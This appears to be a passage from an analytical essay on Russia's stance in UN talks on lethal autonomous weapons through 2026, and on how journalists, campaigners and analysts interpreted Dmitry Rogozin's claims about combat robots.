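Russia now defends the GGE as the only suitable place to discuss these weapons, but it was reluctant to create the group. When more than thirty states supported the idea at a preparatory meeting in August 2016, Russia called it "premature", though it did not block the decision that December. In 2021 and 2024 Russia also called it premature to negotiate rules of behaviour. In November 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said it was premature to claim that the time had come for restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

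Russia has voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS, but it has no veto there and has lost heavily. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The Russian Federation (2024), explaining its vote on the second in committee, said that the sponsors' real aim was to open a parallel track in New York and undermine the GGE. It voted separately against ten paragraphs and complained that the resolution dwelt on the dangers of LAWS and ignored their advantages. The United States joined Russia in voting against the third resolution in 2025.

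The obvious criticism is that Russia prefers the forum where it can't be outvoted. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Russia answers that the GGE includes all the key states developing the technology and is the only place where humanitarian concerns and defence needs can be balanced. That is a good reason to keep the main military powers in the talks, but it does not explain why negotiations there should never begin.

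Russia is open to binding rules for some new technologies. In the same 2025 speech, Vorontsov said Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements on information security.

### The September 2026 draft

The GGE held its last session under the old mandate in early September 2026. Most countries supported the draft report, but Russia and the United States proposed late changes and deletions, diplomats told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reports by The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, lists what disappeared:

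- the requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- human review, before an attack, of military targets that AI had identified;
- the duty to take ethical considerations into account;
- references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who is responsible;
- references to the weapons' design and development;
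- references to international law in general, which the final text narrowed to international humanitarian law.

The report still said that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it kept restrictions on systems that cannot operate lawfully.

The accounts attribute the cuts to both countries together, so it is hard to know which country wanted which cut. Some of the cuts closely fit Russia's papers. Russia had long denied that ethics or human rights alone could justify a ban, and leaving out general international law pushes human rights law aside. Deleting "reliable" is more surprising, because Russia had listed reliability among its own recommended methods of control. If Russia wanted that cut, it presumably objected to a shared obligation, not to reliable weapons.

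The United States was at least as active. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that the United States, like Russia, India and Turkey, wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Washington formally asked at least six countries to back its view of the draft.

### The review conference of November 2026

Russia's first dispute at the Seventh Review Conference was over the rules for observers' statements. The EU attends CCW meetings as an observer and had used its time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that their session stop if any state complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, as Arete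 News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported, and the delegates had to continue in informal meetings without observers. Two years earlier, Russia had praised the GGE for being open to outside organisations.

Russia had made the same demand the week before at two CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, and both ended without an agenda. This suggests that the dispute was not simply a trick to stop talks on autonomous weapons, but it still used up time that supporters of a treaty needed.

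About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reported that, according to two EU diplomats, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

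On the last night, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. According to Løvold, a "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on the morning of 21 November, the draft on the screen still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and these details come from closed meetings. But Reuters also reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome and that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words.

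The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law by 2028, without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium had wanted more but accepted the mandate because they feared getting nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said. The new wording goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument.

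## How journalists, campaigners and analysts used Rogozin's statements

In May 2013, a year before the first Geneva meeting, journalists began linking Rogozin's robots to the campaign for a ban, although the remarks they quoted did not mention the campaign. Campaigners rarely cited him, and the analysts who did treated him mainly as a promoter of Russian technology.

### The press and the "killer robot" label

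RIA Novosti was among the first to cover Rogozin's statements on combat robots alongside the debate over autonomous weapons. Al Defaiya's *Russia Developing Anti-Terror Robots & Systems* (2013), which reprints one of its reports, opens with Rogozin's robots for fighting terrorists and ends with several paragraphs from Human Rights Watch about "killer robots". Human Rights Watch said these did not exist yet and that some experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. RIA Novosti included the same passage in its June report on the planned laboratory in Kovrov.

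Rogozin had not said in either case that a machine would choose its own targets, but a reader could easily have concluded that Human Rights Watch was criticising his robots. The agency was willing to carry the warning, which also suggests that the subject was not yet sensitive in Moscow. Russian diplomats expressed similar fears at the Human Rights Council that month.

A year later, Eremenko based an article on Rogozin's interview and the first Geneva meeting. The headline was about a "killer robot future", although one of the two projects he described was a remote-controlled android. He took Russia's attendance in Geneva as a sign that it understood what it would mean to let machines kill, and did not accuse it of hypocrisy. He also cited Putin's 2006 comment that using battle robots "is impossible without human agency".

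Later coverage apparently changed a remark attributed to Rogozin. In 2014 The Moscow Times wrote that he had expressed an interest in using robots "to neutralize terrorist threats" and limit casualties. In August 2018 the newspaper's *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* reported that Russia had expressed an interest in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for the same two purposes, in almost the same words. Rogozin's 2013 remarks contain no such announcement. Somebody seems to have replaced "robots" with the name of the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

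The 2018 article also recast the 2014 strike system as "combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield", and attributed the news to an unnamed former deputy prime minister. Both claims directly followed the news that Russia would oppose a ban, so his old remarks looked like the motive for the policy. Yet the same article said Russia would reportedly support a French and German declaration asserting human control.

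Other headlines exaggerated the abilities of machines that could do very little. *Putin Meets Russia's New Terminator-Style Robot Warrior* (2015), in The Moscow Times, covered Putin's inspection of a humanoid robot at a military research institute that January. The article acknowledged that the robot carried no visible weapons and moved at a crawl. It added that Russia hoped to deploy armoured vehicles "capable of choosing and attacking targets without any human assistance", but the next sentence said that human operators would give the final permission to fire. That June, The Moscow Times illustrated *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015) with a photograph from Putin's visit. The article reported that a prototype should be able to complete an obstacle course by the end of the year.

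In 2017, Rogozin denied that FEDOR was a Terminator, which gave headline writers the comparison. BGR joked about the denial in *Stay Calm, Citizens*, as did Task and Purpose in *This Russian Gun-Slinging Robot Is Definitely Not A Terminator, Russia Insists*. Task and Purpose did tell its readers that FEDOR's developers had originally meant it for search and rescue.

### What campaigners cited instead

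Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) sets out the positions of 97 countries. The entry on Russia does not mention Rogozin, and all four of its notes cite statements by Russian delegations at the UN. Human Rights Watch writes that Russia doubts autonomous weapons will be "a reality in the near future" but is researching, developing and investing in them. Rogozin's strike system would have been a vivid example of this work, but the note to that sentence cites a Russian statement in Geneva from November 2017.

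The choice suits a survey of what governments say in international meetings. It is also safer, because a delegation speaks for the state, but Russia could dismiss an interview as one minister's bravado.

Mary Wareham had an even better opportunity to cite Rogozin in Moscow in September 2016, when she spoke of "an increasing disconnect" between what states said about autonomous weapons and what they were doing. Russia had said that April that such weapons did not exist, two years after Rogozin, its deputy prime minister, spoke of a system that would strike on its own. But Wareham took her example from the United States, where defence officials were promoting the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan that relied on ever-greater autonomy in weapons and possibly on fully autonomous ones.

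Wareham did not name Rogozin in the speech. She mentioned Russia as one of six countries that Human Rights Watch had identified in 2012 as pursuing autonomous weapons, along with the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom. She may have left him out partly out of politeness, since her host was a Russian think tank. The American example was also stronger evidence, because it was a declared strategy rather than one unexplained phrase.

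One advocacy paper did cite Rogozin. GISWatch's *The future is now* (2019), a chapter on Russia and the campaign, links to his video of FEDOR shooting to show that a robot Russia had just sent into space was also capable of "very lethal actions". The chapter still calls him deputy prime minister, more than a year after he left the post. It also lists "other LAWS" that Russia has developed, including tanks and mine-clearing bulldozers, but says people mostly operate them by remote control, which means they are not LAWS by the usual definitions.

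According to the chapter, Alena Popova, who founded the campaign's Russian affiliate, Ethics and Technology, attended the Geneva talks in August 2019 and appealed to scientists at the Russian Academy of Sciences to join the movement. By then, her organisation had faced no major open opposition from the government.

Campaigners seem to have overlooked Rogozin's most useful remark for their cause. The Moscow Times reported that he feared people would give a machine the right to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike. He said this a month after Wareham's speech, so she could not have used it there, but it is also missing from Human Rights Watch's entry on Russia and from the GISWatch chapter. It would have helped a campaign for human control more than a robot with two pistols, because it showed that a senior Russian official was worried about losing that control.

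Peter Asaro, a spokesman for the campaign, commented on the Russian robot soldier in VICE's *Ivan the Terminator*, but not on anything Rogozin had said. The robot is "Iron Man", an experimental humanoid from the Advanced Research Foundation and possibly an early version of FEDOR. Asaro doubted that it would matter much against NATO. He said Russia could already invade the Baltic states in 24 hours and "some super sophisticated robot isn't going to change that".

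He was more worried about exports to dictators, who often have trouble persuading soldiers to attack their own people. He pointed out that the Egyptian military refused to attack the crowds in Tahrir Square, whereas robots would obey such an order. This is a serious concern, but it applies almost as much to remote-controlled robots as to autonomous ones, since a dictator would need only a few loyal operators.

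Asaro also objected to an argument he had heard from officials at the UN meetings, that no weapon is truly autonomous because humans wrote its software. He called it "an attempt to blur the line". Russia made much the same argument in its 2018 paper.

### How Nadibaidze and Bendett read Russian announcements

In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, explains Russia's interest in military AI partly by its wish for recognition as a great power. She accepts that there are practical reasons too, among them a long border and a shrinking number of military personnel, which Rogozin had also raised in Tomsk. But she argues that Russian leaders have long associated scientific achievement with the country's standing and see AI as the successor to space exploration and nuclear weapons. She quotes Vadim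 Kozyulin of the PIR Center, who called combat robots a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. If robots are meant to serve these purposes, announcing one can help achieve them even if it doesn't work.

Her account may also help explain why Russia opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. GISWatch argued that a ban would benefit Russia by cancelling the advantage of the United States, which spends far more on weapons research. That argument might persuade a government that cared only about the military balance, but one that sees itself as a great power might resent rules designed by other countries, whatever their effect on the balance. The theory is hard to test, because almost any Russian position can be described as a claim to status. Russia might equally oppose a treaty because it expects to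 catch up, or because it does not trust its rivals to comply.

Nadibaidze mentions Rogozin only briefly, as the official who called the Advanced Research Foundation a "scientific and technological predator". She illustrates the contradiction between what Russia says at home and at the UN with Sergei Shoigu's 2021 announcement that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously. Russian diplomats were still describing such weapons as a technology of the future. Shoigu's statement is better evidence than Rogozin's, since Shoigu ran the ministry that buys weapons and puts them into service. Nadibaidze thinks the contradiction shows that Russian politicians, diplomats and officers were still debating how much autonomy they wanted, and she does not conclude that the diplomats were lying.

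Samuel Bendett pays close attention to how much human control an announcement implies. In March 2018 Shoigu said that serial production of combat robots might begin that year. In *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, Bendett (2018) pointed out that the minister had specifically referred to remote-controlled machines. Bendett inferred that real autonomy on the battlefield was "proving elusive" and that the government was therefore concentrating on systems with a human in the loop. He did not mention Rogozin.

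Bendett (2019), in *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*, cites Rogozin's description of the state armament programme for 2018 to 2025 as "inherently innovative" and aimed at "intelligent" weapons. He uses this description as a guide to Russia's plans, which he compares with the results. The Uran-9 had failed in Syria on every major criterion, from its engine to its communications, and the Altius long-range drone was years late.

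By 2023 he was openly sceptical of Rogozin himself. He told Newsweek that Rogozin was "boasting" about Marker (Cook, 2023, *Can Russia's Combat Robots Compete with U.S. Abrams Tanks?*), and told Popular Science that there was "a significant PR element". In the Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit*, he suggested that the deployment owed more to "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" than to any defence ministry test. His evidence was that Marker had gone to Donbas ahead of heavier and better protected robots, including one built on the chassis of a T-72 tank. But he also saw a motive beyond self-promotion, which was that Russia needed something to show in reply to Ukraine, which had taken the initiative in using AI in combat.

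### Did the statements feed an arms race?

Campaigners have long warned of an arms race in military AI. According to East-West Digital News' *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that such a race was "in its infancy" but added that people still controlled the weapons. Rogozin's statements would be evidence of this race if they reflected real programmes that produced working weapons, and if other countries armed themselves in response.

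Russia did have military robotics programmes. In 2014 the defence ministry set a target of making 30% of its combat power robotic by 2025. The Advanced Research Foundation had about 40 projects in 2020 and an estimated budget of $63 million for 2021. But a robotics programme does not necessarily produce autonomous weapons. Rogozin was also often advertising work that would have gone ahead without him. The defence ministry, for example, had opened its own robotics research centre in 2012.

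It is much harder to link these programmes to autonomous weapons. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas 2021), a study of Russian military writing prepared for the US Army, found that full autonomy appeared to be "a goal but not a current capability". Russian specialists wrote that, as of 2019, only a human could decide to open fire. The Unikum control system could direct ten robots at once, give each a role and search for targets, but an operator was responsible for the attack. Such a system came close to meeting the need Rogozin described when he argued that Russia had too few soldiers, with a person still deciding whether to attack.

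Both Russian experts whom Eremenko consulted in 2014 now look partly right. The analyst who called the story nonsense was right to doubt Rogozin's machines, none of which is known to have become an autonomous weapon in service. Alexander Khramchikhin took the subject seriously and predicted that fully autonomous weapons would probably define future warfare, but declined to say when. Russia has since moved in that direction with drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, has been seen selecting targets independently and coordinating with other drones in a group.

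The V2U shows that Russian interest in autonomy is more than talk. But it doesn't vindicate Rogozin, who promoted androids and armoured vehicles from the state defence industry. Bondar finds that Russian drone innovation tends to begin outside that industry, with civilian engineers and volunteers, and that the state expands a project only after it has proved effective in battle. Autonomy remains difficult for ground robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that a robot needs a great deal of computing power to cross a battlefield autonomously. An onboard computer makes the robot expensive, while a remote one requires a radio link that the enemy can attack.

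There is even less evidence that rivals responded to Rogozin. Bendett's 2019 article comes closest, because it cites Rogozin and urges the United States to prepare for Russia's unmanned and autonomous weapons, but it does not show that the United States did so. Its recommendation also rests on much more than Rogozin's words, including Russia's fleet of more than 2,100 military drones and its experience in Syria. Nadibaidze describes influence in the other direction as well, in "a vicious competitive cycle" where Russian officials watch the United States and feel pressure to reduce the human role in war. Peter Warren Singer, a specialist in military robots at the think tank New America, told VICE that more than 80 countries had military robots because they expected an advantage from them, a motive that does not depend on Rogozin's statements.

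Still, a false boast about a weapon can drive an arms race if a rival believes the weapon might work. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the UN's digital library, describes an "insecurity spiral" in which states feel threatened by what they see others pursuing. Competition also encourages states to hide their real progress, which makes a boast harder to check. Wareham's distrust of governments' promises not to build these weapons rested on the same logic.

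The reply is sound in general but weaker in Rogozin's case, because the specialists who followed him were skeptical of his claims. Singer said that Moscow often tailored such declarations to a domestic audience, and that some were fake, such as state media reports that the Syrian army had used Russian robots. A defence ministry that listened to Singer or Bendett would have had little reason to fear FEDOR or Marker. It might still have worried about Russia's broader effort to develop autonomous weapons, and the V2U suggests that this worry would have been justified.
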